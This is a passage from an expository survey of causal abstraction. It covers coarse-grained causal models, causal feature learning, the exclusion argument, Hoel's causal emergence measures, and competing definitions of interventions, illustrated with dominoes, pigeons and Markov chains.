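- The variable's causes become direct causes of its effects.
- Any two of its effects acquire a hidden common cause.
- If the variable shares a hidden cause with another variable, that hidden cause also affects the variable's effects.

The resulting graph provably contains exactly the connections that the coarse model needs. Researchers can answer a question about the coarse variables from data exactly when standard causal inference methods can answer it using this graph. For example, if a cheap plan has an effect of 0.74 for the 70 per cent of customers who belong to company A and 0.26 for the rest, its overall effect is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 0.6.

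The added connections can also make an effect impossible to determine from the available data. In another version of the example, the records list each customer's hospital but not the insurance company, which influences both the hospital and the plan. If the records distinguish all three plans, the effect of a plan is the approval rate among customers who have it. Once the data scientist merges plans 1 and 2, the unrecorded company influences both whether a customer has a cheap plan and which cheap plan it is. This makes the company a hidden common cause of the coarse plan and the claim, so in general the records no longer determine the effect of choosing a cheap plan.

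### The image experiments

Xia and Bareinboim tested the added connections on colored images of handwritten digits. Odd digits were red and even digits were blue, each with probability 0.9. Blue images were light and red images were dark, each with probability 0.7. A separate label gave the color and was wrong with probability 0.1. The coarse model recorded only whether an image was light or dark. The task was to estimate how often the label would be "red" for images of a 0 if someone made them light.

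These probabilities imply an answer of about 14 per cent for a 0, but about 74 per cent for a 1, because light images of odd digits are still mostly red. A neural network that used the graph without a direct arrow from digit to label had to give the same answer for every digit, and did not learn the correct value however much data it had. When the graph included the arrow, the network's error fell as the data increased, and was lower than that of a network trained on the full images, which had to model many more variables.

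In a second experiment, neural networks generated images of digits to answer three kinds of question. Digits and colors were correlated in the data, so that zeros were usually red and fives cyan. An image of an observed 0 should therefore usually be red, but setting the digit to 0 should produce zeros of all colors. If the digit was originally a 5, setting it to 0 should usually produce a cyan zero. An earlier method succeeded when it compressed each image to 16 numbers but failed when it used a single bit. The new method succeeded even with one bit, because it sampled the missing detail from the learned distribution.

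Both experiments used artificial data, and the networks that used the projected method relied on a correct causal graph. The results support the theory but do not show how well the method works when researchers have to guess the graph. The good images from a one-digit code are also weak evidence that the code preserves much about the original, since the network can generate a realistic image even when the code preserves almost nothing.

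### When the agent acts differently

The weights in a projected abstraction describe how detailed values arose in the past. A new way of acting can change them, as it can change the distribution inside a block of a Markov chain. Suppose a program starts moving customers of company A to cheap plans and always picks plan 2 because it costs slightly less. The model predicts an approval rate of 0.74, but the actual rate is 0.1.

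More generally, let β be the proportion of customers for whom the program picks plan 1. The actual approval rate is 0.1 + 0.8β, so the model's error is

0.8 × |0.8 − β|

The first factor is the difference between the effects of the two plans, and the second is how much the program's choices differ from past ones. The prediction is reliable if either factor is small. If the program's designers know β, they can replace the old weights with the new ones. Otherwise, they can still conclude that the rate lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

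The same problem arises for the robot that moves a middle domino 10 mm away from the first. Suppose half the rows with the model state (yes, yes) are loose and half are tight. A model that averages over them predicts that a push will topple one domino or three with equal probability. This is correct until the robot learns to place dominoes closer together, which makes most rows tight and its model of pushing wrong. An agent that relies on such averages therefore has to re-estimate them whenever it changes its policies.

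### Grouping states by their effects

The problems above arise because someone chose a coarse variable first and examined its effects later. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) reverse the order with a method called causal feature learning, which gives two detailed states the same coarse value if setting either one has the same effect.

Chalupka and colleagues define a causal partition for images that influence some behavior, such as whether a person presses a button. A manipulation changes only the pixels and leaves any hidden causes of the image as they were. The partition puts two images in the same class if the behavior is equally likely after a manipulation produces either one. They define the visual cause of the behavior as the variable whose value is the image's causal class, though whether such a variable is a cause in its own right is a further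 question.

How states group into causal classes depends on the chosen behavior. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, so all pictures of the barometer belong to one causal class when the behavior is the weather. But the needle's position can affect whether someone packs an umbrella, and for that behavior the pictures fall into several classes. With the invented cholesterol numbers, grouping by effect on risk gives the difference between LDL and HDL, not their total.

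Causal feature learning requires only that merged states give each outcome the same probability, which is a weaker requirement than the abstract invariance condition. For example, suppose half of all patients have a certain gene, one drug cures only patients with the gene, and another cures only patients without it. Each drug cures 50 per cent of patients, so causal feature learning merges them. The invariance condition forbids this because the drugs have different effects on each patient. Merging the drugs is harmless unless a doctor can test for the gene and so needs to distinguish them.

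### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Testing every image by manipulation is usually impossible, since even a 10 × 10 black-and-white grid has about 10³⁰ possible images. Observations are easier to collect, and they give another grouping, the observational partition, which puts two images in the same class if the behavior is equally probable when each image occurs without manipulation.

Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the difference with images that may contain vertical and horizontal bars. A hidden coin toss determines whether there is a vertical bar, and a second determines whether there is a horizontal one. The behavior depends on the horizontal bar and directly on the first coin, but not on the vertical bar. The probabilities below are invented.

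| Bars in the image | First coin | Probability of the behavior when the image occurs by itself | Probability when someone sets the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | tails | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Vertical only | heads | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Horizontal only | tails | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both | heads | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Setting the image does not change the coin, so the last column shows the average over heads and tails. This average is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 without a horizontal bar and (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 with one. The four observational classes therefore form two causal classes, each consisting of two whole observational classes.

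This is the normal case. The Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one for almost all probability distributions, which means that merging observational classes, without splitting any, can produce the causal classes. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of distributions considered. Changing 0.5 in the table to 0.3 creates an exception. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then have the same observed probability, 0.3, but setting them gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. A slight change to either of the matching probabilities removes the exception.

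In the original version of the theorem, Chalupka and colleagues fix an observational partition and consider all distributions that produce it, which makes the claim too strong. If the fixed partition already puts the vertical-only and horizontal-only images together, every distribution considered contains the coincidence, and almost all of them give the two kinds of image different causal effects. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) avoids this problem by instead fixing the causal partition and a grouping based on the hidden causes. It also extends the theorem to continuous variables by dividing their values into bins.

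The four observed probabilities alone do not reveal which classes to merge, so *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) overstates the result when it summarises it as showing that observational data are almost always enough to learn the causal grouping. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) describes the remaining step of experimenting on the observational classes and merging those with the same effects. In the example, four manipulations are enough, one for each class, if each is repeated often enough to estimate a probability.

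An agent may still want to remember the distinctions that the causal partition removes. Chalupka and colleagues define a second variable, the spurious correlate, to distinguish the observational classes within each causal class. In the example, it records whether there is a vertical bar. The two variables together predict the behavior as well as the whole image does. An agent can therefore use both to predict what it will see, and only the visual cause to decide how to change the image.

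The method groups states by a single effect, which may not be enough for an agent that acts several times. In the cholesterol example, the (LDL, HDL) pairs (150, 50) and (120, 20) both have a risk of 100, so grouping by risk merges them. If a drug then halves LDL, the pairs become (75, 50) and (60, 20), with risks of 25 and 40. The difference between LDL and HDL predicts the present risk, but not the effect of the drug. The risks with and without the drug together determine both LDL and HDL, so a veridical model that includes the drug has to keep both levels.

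## Whether coarse-grained states do causal work

People say that a domino fell because its neighbour hit it, or that a heater switched off because the room reached 20 °C. These explanations use only coarse states. But the micro-state and the laws of physics already determine what happens next, so it is unclear whether a temperature or a fallen domino causes anything or only summarises what the particles do. The commuting condition doesn't settle this, because it does not involve causes. Philosophers have mostly asked the question about minds, where the problem is whether a desire can move an arm if the neurons are already sufficient to move it.

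### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument that such coarse states do no causal work. Applied to temperatures and dominoes, it has five premises:

- Dependence: the micro-state fixes the coarse state, so a room's temperature can't change unless its particles do.
- Distinctness: the coarse state is not the same thing as the micro-state, since many arrangements of particles give 20 °C.
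- Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, which here is an earlier micro-state.
- Exclusion: an event has only one sufficient cause, unless separate causes happen to coincide, as when two stones hit a window at once.
- No widespread coincidence: coarse states and micro-states don't coincide in this way every time something happens.

So the micro-state, not the temperature, makes the heater switch off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes this kind of argument as the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that behavior has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental one. If the argument is sound, it applies equally to the causes that chemists and economists study.

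Most of the premises hold in Cohen's framework. The coarse-graining map φ is a function that merges micro-states, which gives dependence and distinctness, and T_a determines the next micro-state, which gives closure. The argument therefore rests on exclusion, where the comparison with the two stones is weak. The stones are separate objects, and either could have missed, but a temperature is not separate from the particles in this way. Stephen Yablo made the point with a pigeon that has learned to peck at round red patches. It is sufficient for a peck that a patch is round and red, but nobody would conclude that its redness is irrelevant.

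Kim's exclusion argument is more plausible if, as he assumed, causing something means producing it. On that view, the particles push the heater's switch and the temperature adds no push of its own. Most replies to Kim therefore start from a different idea of causation.

### Proportionality

Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. In an example that *Proportionality* (2021) retells, a pigeon called Sophie pecks only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that the target's redness, not its scarlet color, caused the peck, because Sophie would have pecked at any other red too. "Colored" would be too general, since she ignores blue targets. Redness is therefore proportional to the effect. Similarly, "a gap under 50 mm" is proportional to a domino's fall, while "a gap of 30 mm" is too specific.

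Replacing the scarlet target with a green one would have prevented the peck, so it is hard to deny that the scarlet color was a cause. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, treats proportionality as something that true causal claims have to different degrees. This weaker version is still enough to answer Kim, because if the target's scarlet color and its red color both caused Sophie to peck, a specific cause does not exclude a more general one.

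Proportionality has another difficulty as a way of choosing the right level. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that criteria of this kind favor either explanations at too low a level or ones so general that they are almost vacuous. The coarsest veridical model is almost vacuous when the only action is to do nothing, because it then has exactly one state for each outcome. Its explanation of why three dominoes fell is that the row was in a state that leads to three dominoes falling. Adding actions makes the states more informative, because they must then support predictions about what happens after the robot places a barrier or moves a piece.

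The right level also depends on how finely one describes the effect. In Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee's example of a penalty kick, a rough description of the kick is enough to predict whether the ball goes left or right, but predicting exactly where it enters the goal may require every detail.

### Difference-making

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, understand causes as difference-makers. On their account, a property F makes a difference to an effect G if two conditions hold:

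- if F were present, G would be present
- if F were absent, G would be absent

Each condition concerns the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Sophie would peck if the target were red and wouldn't if it were not, so its redness makes a difference to her pecking. Its being scarlet fails the second condition if the most similar non-scarlet targets are other shades of red, because she would still peck at those. List and Menzies conclude that one version of the exclusion principle supports higher-level causes, since here the coarse cause, redness, excludes the fine one, scarlet.

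List and Menzies also argue that whether the exclusion principle holds is contingent. Suppose the experimenter has only scarlet and green cards. If the target had not been scarlet, it would have been green, and Sophie the pigeon would not have pecked. In that case, both the target's redness and its scarlet color make a difference, although nothing about the pigeon or the target has changed. This makes the account less useful for identifying which properties have causal power, since the answer can depend on which other cards the experimenter has. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two objections to the account and develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work, which calls into question whether the exclusion principle fails for difference-makers.

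Difference-making is also more local than veridicality. Suppose the robot moves the middle domino 10 mm away from the first and then pushes the first. If the first gap was 20 mm, the fact that a fall could cross it makes a difference to whether the middle domino falls, because the middle domino still falls in all similar rows with a crossable gap and would not fall with an uncrossable one. If the gap was 39.9 mm, however, some similar rows have gaps of 40.1 mm, which the move widens past 50 mm, so the same coarse property fails the first condition. The two-entry domino model is not veridical for this move, because the commuting condition has to hold for every micro-state, but its entries can still make a difference in particular rows. Conversely, a complete copy of the world is veridical, but its states are usually too specific to be difference-makers.

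### Conditional irrelevance and the commuting condition

Woodward also introduces conditional irrelevance, which is closer to veridicality. Let H be a coarse variable, L the finer detail beneath it and E an effect. L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given H, if changing L can change E, but not while H is held fixed. For example, changing the target's exact shade can change whether Sophie pecks, but only if it changes whether the target is red.

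To apply this to an action a, let L be the micro-state s, H the model state φ(s), and E the next model state φ(T_a(s)). Conditional irrelevance then requires that

φ(s) = φ(s′) implies φ(T_a(s)) = φ(T_a(s′))

This is the earlier test for whether a suitable F_a exists. If E is instead the outcome ψ(P(s)), it becomes the corresponding test for Q. Lumpability imposes the same requirement on probabilities, and the abstract invariance condition imposes it on the equations of a causal model.

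The commuting condition is stronger than conditional irrelevance for one chosen effect, because the effect is itself a model state and becomes the cause at the next step. The condition must also hold for every action in the set, so LDL minus HDL was no longer enough once the actions included a drug that could halve LDL.

*Autonomy generalised* extends Woodward's idea to dynamics and laws, and allows autonomy to be partial, so that only some fine details matter. Average temperature is almost fully autonomous for the small copper ball but much less so for the baked potato, so it is a poor candidate for the cause of the potato's cooling.

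Someone who understands causation as production can accept all of this and still say that only the particles produce anything. But conditional irrelevance is a more useful notion for an agent that wants to change an outcome, because it implies that rearranging the details while keeping the coarse state fixed would be wasted effort. In this sense, temperatures and fallen dominoes do causal work, although the particles produce all the same effects.

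### Effective information

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that a coarse level can have more causal power than the fine level on which it depends. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued for this in 2013 and called it causal emergence. They measured causal power by effective information, which is the average amount one learns about an intervention by observing its effect, if all interventions are equally likely. For a Markov chain with n states,

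EI = (1/n) Σ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄), summed over all states i

where pᵢ is the distribution of the next state after someone sets the system to state i, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far one distribution is from another. Equivalently, EI is the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of p̄ minus the average entropy of the pᵢ.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven with equal probability. The eighth state always stays put. Setting each state with probability 1/8 makes all eight next states equally likely overall, so p̄ has an entropy of 3 bits. The distribution after an intervention has an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, for the first seven states and 0 for the eighth. So

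EI = 3 − (7/8) × 2.81 ≈ 0.54 bits

Merging the first seven states into one leaves two coarse states. Each always leads to itself, so observing the effect reveals which one somebody set. With two equally likely interventions, this gives 1 bit. On this measure, the coarse description has nearly twice the causal power of the fine one, even though the fine description completely determines the coarse one.

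Coarse-graining can raise effective information even when the fine level has no noise. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six logic gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits. The fine-level value is low because many fine-level states lead to the same next state.

### Two distributions over interventions

The comparison changes more than the level of description. In Hoel's definition, setting a coarse state means setting one of its micro-states at random, with equal probability. If the two coarse states each have probability 1/2, the eighth micro-state therefore also has probability 1/2, and each of the other seven has probability 1/14. The fine-level score uses 1/8 for every state. Using the same distribution at both levels removes the difference:

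| Distribution over interventions | Fine level | Two-state version |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight states with probability 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| The eighth state with probability 1/2, the others with 1/14 each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The same holds in general. The coarse intervention and effect are functions of the fine ones, so under a shared distribution the coarse pair cannot have more mutual information than the fine pair. If the coarse level has more effective information, the increase must come from the change of distribution.

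Hoel accepts that moving to a coarse model "warps" the distribution, and compares this with sending messages over a noisy channel. A sender can often transmit more information by using some signals more often than others, and the channel's capacity is the highest achievable rate. In the example the capacity is 1 bit, which the two-state model reaches. Eberhardt and Lee reply that capacity describes how a sender ought to use a channel. It is an empirical question whether anything in nature acts on a system with those probabilities, so the measure identifies at most potential causal emergence. Hoel suggests that such inputs may sometimes occur in nature, but this does not show that they usually do.

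Eberhardt and Lee also object that maximizing effective information can merge states with quite different effects. The following chain, with invented numbers, shows how this can make a model wrong.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full chain has about 0.73 bits of effective information, and merging states 1 and 2 raises this to about 0.76, the highest value for any grouping. But state 1 never leads directly to state 3, while state 2 does so one time in five. The merged model averages these probabilities with equal weights and gives 0.1, which is wrong for both states. Even if an average is acceptable, equal weights are hard to justify. For example, setting a thermostat does not make every arrangement of gas particles with the right temperature equally likely.

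Their other main example concerns time. One can find the best grouping of states for a single step and then run the coarse model for two steps, or find the best grouping for two steps directly. In a three-state chain, one method merges two states and the other keeps all three separate. The supposedly emergent level can therefore depend on how often someone measures the system. A veridical model does not have this problem because it remains correct over any number of steps.

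Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that the approach supports only an epistemic form of emergence, which concerns what someone can learn by intervening. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, repeats his remark that one of Hoel's essays contained hardly anything "the world's most orthodox reductionist would disagree with". The arithmetic supports these deflationary readings, because an experimenter who controls the fine states can also choose the better distribution.

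### The 2025 revision

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), later published in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), revised the theory by replacing effective information with scores built from two quantities. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when a different cause occurs. In the information-based version, the score equals effective information divided by log₂ n, its largest possible value for n states. For the eight-state chain, this score is 0.18 at the fine level and 1 at the coarse level.

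Hoel also no longer looks for a single best level. He merges states step by step and credits each level with its improvement over the previous one. Coarse levels then add to the fine level's causal contribution instead of replacing it, which is his new answer to the exclusion argument.

Hoel's revised method starts the chain in every possible state and discards a grouping unless the fine and coarse descriptions agree about the next five steps. Agreement on the first step alone requires the grouping to be lumpable, so the method rules out the merger in the three-state table. This largely answers the objection about merging states with different effects, though the choice among the remaining groupings could still depend on step length.

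Hoel still recommends treating all states at a level as equally likely, but reports that gains also appear when the coarse distribution comes from summing the fine-level probabilities. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which Hoel wrote with Renzo Comolatti, found gains under several distributions and many measures of causation, mostly where the fine level was noisy. *Consilience in Causation* reports the same for more than a dozen measures. Nearly all of these measures are built from sufficiency and necessity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

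The revised score can be higher at the coarse level solely because it divides by a smaller number. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves to any member of its own group with equal probability. If all eight states are equally likely, so are the two groups, so the objection about different distributions does not apply. Both levels have exactly 1 bit of effective information. The revised score divides this by 3 at the fine level and by 1 at the coarse level, giving 1/3 and 1.

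Sufficiency and necessity are clearer if we fix the effect, say as the next state lying in the first group. Setting the system to state 1 is sufficient for this, and so is setting it to the first group, so coarse-graining the cause adds nothing to sufficiency. But three of the other seven states also lead to the first group, so the necessity of state 1 is only 4/7, while that of the group is 1. This quantifies Yablo's point about scarlet and red. The revision gives a useful measure of proportionality, but it doesn't show that the coarse level has causal power the fine level lacks.

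Even these gains require some uncertainty at the fine level. Hoel acknowledges that causal emergence vanishes if every micro-state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one, but considers most causal models in science far from this case. In Cohen's framework, T_a is deterministic, so emergence could arise only from actions that take different micro-states to the same one.

### Veridical models and the best causal description

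Whether a coarse model is veridical is a separate question from whether its level gives the best causal description. Hoel similarly points out that consistency identifies valid descriptions but does not measure what they contribute. A single-state model, for example, is consistent with any chain but contributes nothing. Conversely, in the three-state example, the grouping with the most effective information gives wrong predictions.

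Several models of one system can also be veridical at the same time. The two-entry domino model and the model that records exact widths and barriers are both veridical for placing barriers, and the conditions for veridicality don't determine whether the middle domino fell because the gap was crossable or because it was 30 mm wide. Someone explaining why that domino fell has reason to choose the coarser description, because any other crossable gap would have had the same result, but they would need the widths to plan how to move the dominoes next.

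## Which actions count as interventions

A causal model predicts what would happen if somebody set a variable to a value, but a robot can only run motor commands. Suppose a model of five dominoes in a row predicts that if domino 3 stays up, dominoes 4 and 5 will stay up too. The robot could keep domino 3 up by gluing it to the table, by holding it with the gripper, or by not pushing the row at all. The standard definition of an intervention describes a change to equations, so it doesn't determine which of these policies counts as "setting domino 3". Someone has to match policies to changes in the model, and the match affects whether the model's predictions are correct.

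### Woodward's conditions

The best-known philosophical answer comes from Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. On his account, an action is an intervention on a variable X with respect to a particular effect Y. Let X be whether domino 3 falls, Y whether domino 4 falls, and the action gluing domino 3 to the table. Slightly simplified, Woodward's conditions are:

- The action causes X to have the value it has. Here, the glue keeps domino 3 up.
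- The action overrides all other causes of X. A glued domino stays up whatever domino 2 does.
- The action affects Y only through X, if at all. This fails if the arm knocks over domino 4 while applying the glue.
- The action is independent of any cause of Y that bypasses X. This fails if the robot uses glue only in rows where domino 4 is too far away for domino 3 to reach.

The override condition affects what an agent should infer from its own actions. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light came before both a noise and food. When the rats were later given a lever that produced the noise, they searched for food less after pressing it than after hearing the noise on its own, as if they understood that a noise they had made was no sign of the light. The experimenters cautioned that this doesn't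 prove rats can deliberately intervene to bring about an effect.

All four conditions refer to causes. Woodward replies that this isn't viciously circular, because we can check them without already knowing whether X affects Y. For instance, we can see whether the arm touched domino 4 without knowing whether domino 3 can knock it over. But we do need to know what else the arm affects, and if we can learn this only through further interventions, we have to check the conditions for those too. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, credit this regress objection to Michael Baumgartner. People avoid this regress in practice because they already know a lot about arms and glue, but a robot that learns from scratch doesn't have that knowledge.

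### Determination and effectiveness

Cohen starts from policies instead, and defines interventions by what an agent can still predict after running them. The outcome needs to consist of variables, and here there is one for each domino, with the values "falls" and "stays up". Let Q_I(z) be the part of the predicted outcome Q(z) that concerns a set of variables I. After an action a, the variables I determine the variables J if there is a function f such that

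Q_J(F_a(z)) = f(Q_I(F_a(z))) for every model state z

An action is effective if it gives J the same outcome from every model state, so that predicting J requires no other variable. Gluing domino 3 is effective at keeping it up, but placing a barrier in the second gap is not, because domino 3 still falls if the robot pushes it directly. The barrier is effective only in a context, meaning a restricted set of states, such as those where the robot will push domino 1.

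Determination is too weak to identify causes. Suppose an action s sets up five dominoes 20 mm apart and selects domino 1 for a push to the right. All five then fall, whatever was on the table before. You can infer that domino 1 fell from the fact that domino 5 fell, and vice versa, so each determines the other. The function f isn't unique either. It must map "falls" to "falls", but it can map "stays up" to either outcome, because no domino stays up. "Domino 5 does whatever domino 2 does" and "domino 5 falls regardless of domino 2" therefore both pass the test.

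To tell these functions apart, the robot has to act between setting up the row and pushing it. Trying other actions before s doesn't help, because the equation already covers every state they could produce.

### Mechanisms and surgical interventions

A determination is invariant under a later action b if it still holds, with the same f, when the agent does a and then b. Cohen calls a determination a mechanism if it is invariant under many later actions. The table shows tests of three rules for predicting domino 5. All three are correct immediately after s.

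| Action after s | Dominoes that fall | "5 always falls" | "5 falls if and only if 3 does" | "5 falls if and only if 4 does" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Barrier in the first gap | 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Barrier in the third gap | 1, 2, 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Push domino 4 instead of 1 | 4, 5 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Barrier in the fourth gap | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

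Only the rule that uses the immediate neighbour holds under most of these actions, so it is the best candidate for a mechanism. A barrier in the fourth gap breaks that rule and establishes a new one, "5 stays up". Adding barriers elsewhere or pushing any of the first four dominoes doesn't break the new rule.

An action is a surgical intervention, relative to a set of mechanisms, if it breaks exactly one of them and puts a new mechanism for the same variable in its place. For the five dominoes, the mechanisms are the rules "domino 1 falls" and, for each later domino, "it falls if and only if its left neighbour does". Placing any barrier in the table is surgical because it breaks exactly one of these five rules.

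Surgicality also gives the rules a direction, which invariance alone does not. "5 falls if and only if 4 does" is logically the same as "4 falls if and only if 5 does", so every action that breaks one breaks the other. But if we read the whole row from right to left, the rules are "5 falls" and "each other domino falls if and only if its right neighbour does". A barrier in the fourth gap then breaks two rules, because domino 5 stays up and domino 4 falls even though domino 5 doesn't, so barriers are surgical only if the arrows point from left to right.

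Whether an action is surgical also depends on the choice of variables. Pushing domino 4 instead of domino 1 breaks two of the left-to-right rules, because domino 1 no longer falls and domino 4 falls without domino 3. If the model also has a variable that specifies which domino the robot pushes, the same action changes only the rule for that variable. Cohen adds that mechanisms exist in the agent's model, not in the underlying system, whose outcomes aren't divided into variables.

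### Encoding a structural causal model

Any SCM fits this framework if the state consists of the background values and the current equations. Cohen gives each internal variable a slot that holds either its normal equation or a fixed value. One action resets every slot to its normal equation. For each variable and value, a separate action puts that value in the variable's slot and leaves everything else unchanged.

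In the earlier example of a physician's treatment X and a patient's recovery Y, each variable has its own slot. Setting X to 0 and Y to 1 gives the same result in either order, because the two interventions change different slots. Interventions on different variables therefore commute. Setting X to 0 and then to 1 leaves only the 1, so a later intervention on the same variable overwrites the earlier one. Each such intervention is also surgical, because every other variable still obeys the equation in its slot.

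Real actions need not behave like setting a variable in an SCM. Moving a domino 10 mm twice moves it 20 mm, so the second move adds to the first instead of overwriting it. Gluing a domino and then trying to move it leaves it in its old position, but moving it and then gluing it leaves it in a new one, so these actions don't commute. The functions F_a can represent both cases.

Cohen also argues that a single causal graph cannot usefully describe all domino layouts. If the robot pushes a row from the right instead of the left, all the arrows between neighbours reverse. If a fork in the row leads into a loop, turning one domino at the fork can reverse every arrow in the loop. The usual interventions on an SCM remove arrows or change equations but don't reverse arrows.

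A single graph for every layout would need every arrow that some layout might need. If the robot can place five dominoes anywhere, any domino might knock over any other, which requires 20 arrows. Because that graph is the same for every layout, it doesn't help to predict which dominoes will fall in a given one. It also contains loops, which many methods for SCMs do not allow. An action model avoids the problem by treating the layout as part of the state, and a graph can then describe the mechanisms in one context.

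### The circular reading

The definition of an intervention can also make a causal model impossible to refute. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged.

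Omar's first attempt changes the distribution of B without fixing its value, and Sofia replies that he hasn't set B. His second attempt gives B = 5 and A = 1, and she replies that he has intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, B is 5 and A keeps its old distribution, which Sofia takes as confirmation of her model. But a rival who believes that B causes A could argue in the same way, and neither of them would ever have to give up their model. Under the rival's model, setting B to 5 gives A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, so the rival would dismiss the third attempt as an intervention on both variables.

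Jørgensen and colleagues analyse the problem with causal Bayesian networks. Such a network has a graph without loops and gives each variable a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. An intervention replaces one or more of these distributions. A separate rule, called an interpretation, determines which real actions count as which interventions. The network is valid for interventions if every action that counts as an intervention produces the distribution that the network predicts.

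Sofia applies the mathematical definition directly. She counts an action as an intervention on B only if it gives B the intended distribution, leaves the distribution of every other variable given its causes unchanged, and creates no dependencies that the graph rules out. An action meets these requirements exactly when it produces the predicted distribution. So under this reading, every causal Bayesian network that fits the observational data is also valid for interventions, whichever way its arrows point.

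### Four requirements that lead to a circle

A better interpretation is harder to find than it might seem. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements, each of which looks reasonable:

- Matching: if an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention on its list, it counts as that intervention.
- Uniqueness: an action doesn't count as two interventions with different predictions.
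- List independence: whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- No new dependencies: an action that creates dependencies ruled out by the graph doesn't count as any intervention.

Any interpretation with all four properties is the circular one, at least for actions that change the observed distribution. Suppose an action a counts as an intervention d. Since a creates no new dependencies, the network has some intervention b, perhaps one that replaces every variable's distribution, that predicts exactly what a does. If b is added to the list, a counts as b by matching and still counts as d by list independence. By uniqueness, b and d make the same prediction. So d correctly predicts what a does, and no action can refute the network.

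### Five readings that allow refutation

An interpretation has to give up at least one requirement to avoid the circle. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five interpretations that do this. The names in the table are informal.

| Reading | When an action counts as an intervention | Requirement given up |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | It makes the target variables independent of their causes, while every other variable still depends on its causes or, if it has none, keeps its distribution | Matching |
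| Single-variable | It gives the targets the intended distributions, and these differ from the usual ones; changes to other variables don't disqualify it | Uniqueness |
| Ranked | It matches a listed intervention exactly or, if there is no match, counts as the highest-ranked one that the single-variable reading allows | List independence |
| Markov | It meets the circular reading's conditions, except that it may create new dependencies | No new dependencies |
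| Simplest action | It is the least complex action that the single-variable reading allows for that intervention | Matching and uniqueness |

These readings differ in usefulness. The ranked reading is mainly useful for showing that list independence doesn't follow from the other requirements. The Markov reading can refute a network only if some pair of variables in it has no arrow between them, so it could not settle the dispute between Sofia and her rival.

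The single-variable reading is much stricter. Suppose the arm knocks over domino 5 while gluing domino 3. Under the circular reading, this is an intervention on both dominoes. Under the single-variable reading, it is still an intervention on domino 3, so the model fails if it predicts that domino 5 stays standing. The drawback is that a single clumsy action can refute a model that correctly predicts the effects of careful actions.

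In the paper's motivating example, researchers pay inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, to find out how smoking affects the heart. If participants also start exercising to compensate, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking alone. The simplest-action reading is meant to exclude such cases. Smoking and exercising is more complex than just smoking, so it doesn't count as an intervention on smoking.

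The single-variable and simplest-action readings can give different results for the same model. Suppose someone chooses among six positions with equal probability. Positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left, and 4, 5 and 6 are on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and the others give −1. A coarse model that includes only the side and the reward predicts that going left gives +1 with probability 2/3.

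Always going to position 1 is one way of going left, and it gives +1 every time. Under the single-variable reading, this refutes the coarse model. Under the simplest-action reading, whether the model is valid depends on how complexity is defined. If a more specific choice of position is more complex, the simplest way to go left is to choose among positions 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. This gives +1 two times out of three, and the model is valid. If complexity is the number of steps, the simplest action is to go to position 2, which is closest to the start. This always gives −1, so the model is invalid.

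The example shows how much this reading depends on the measure of complexity. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the measure has to come from outside the model. If we defined an action's complexity as the number of variables it intervenes on according to the model, the reading would be circular again.

### Starting from elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, also use simple actions, but to define causal direction. They imagine a box with several knobs and several voltage displays. Opening the box and following the wires to find out whether a knob intervenes on only one voltage is no easier than following the wires between the voltages themselves, and a variable such as gross national product has no wires to follow.

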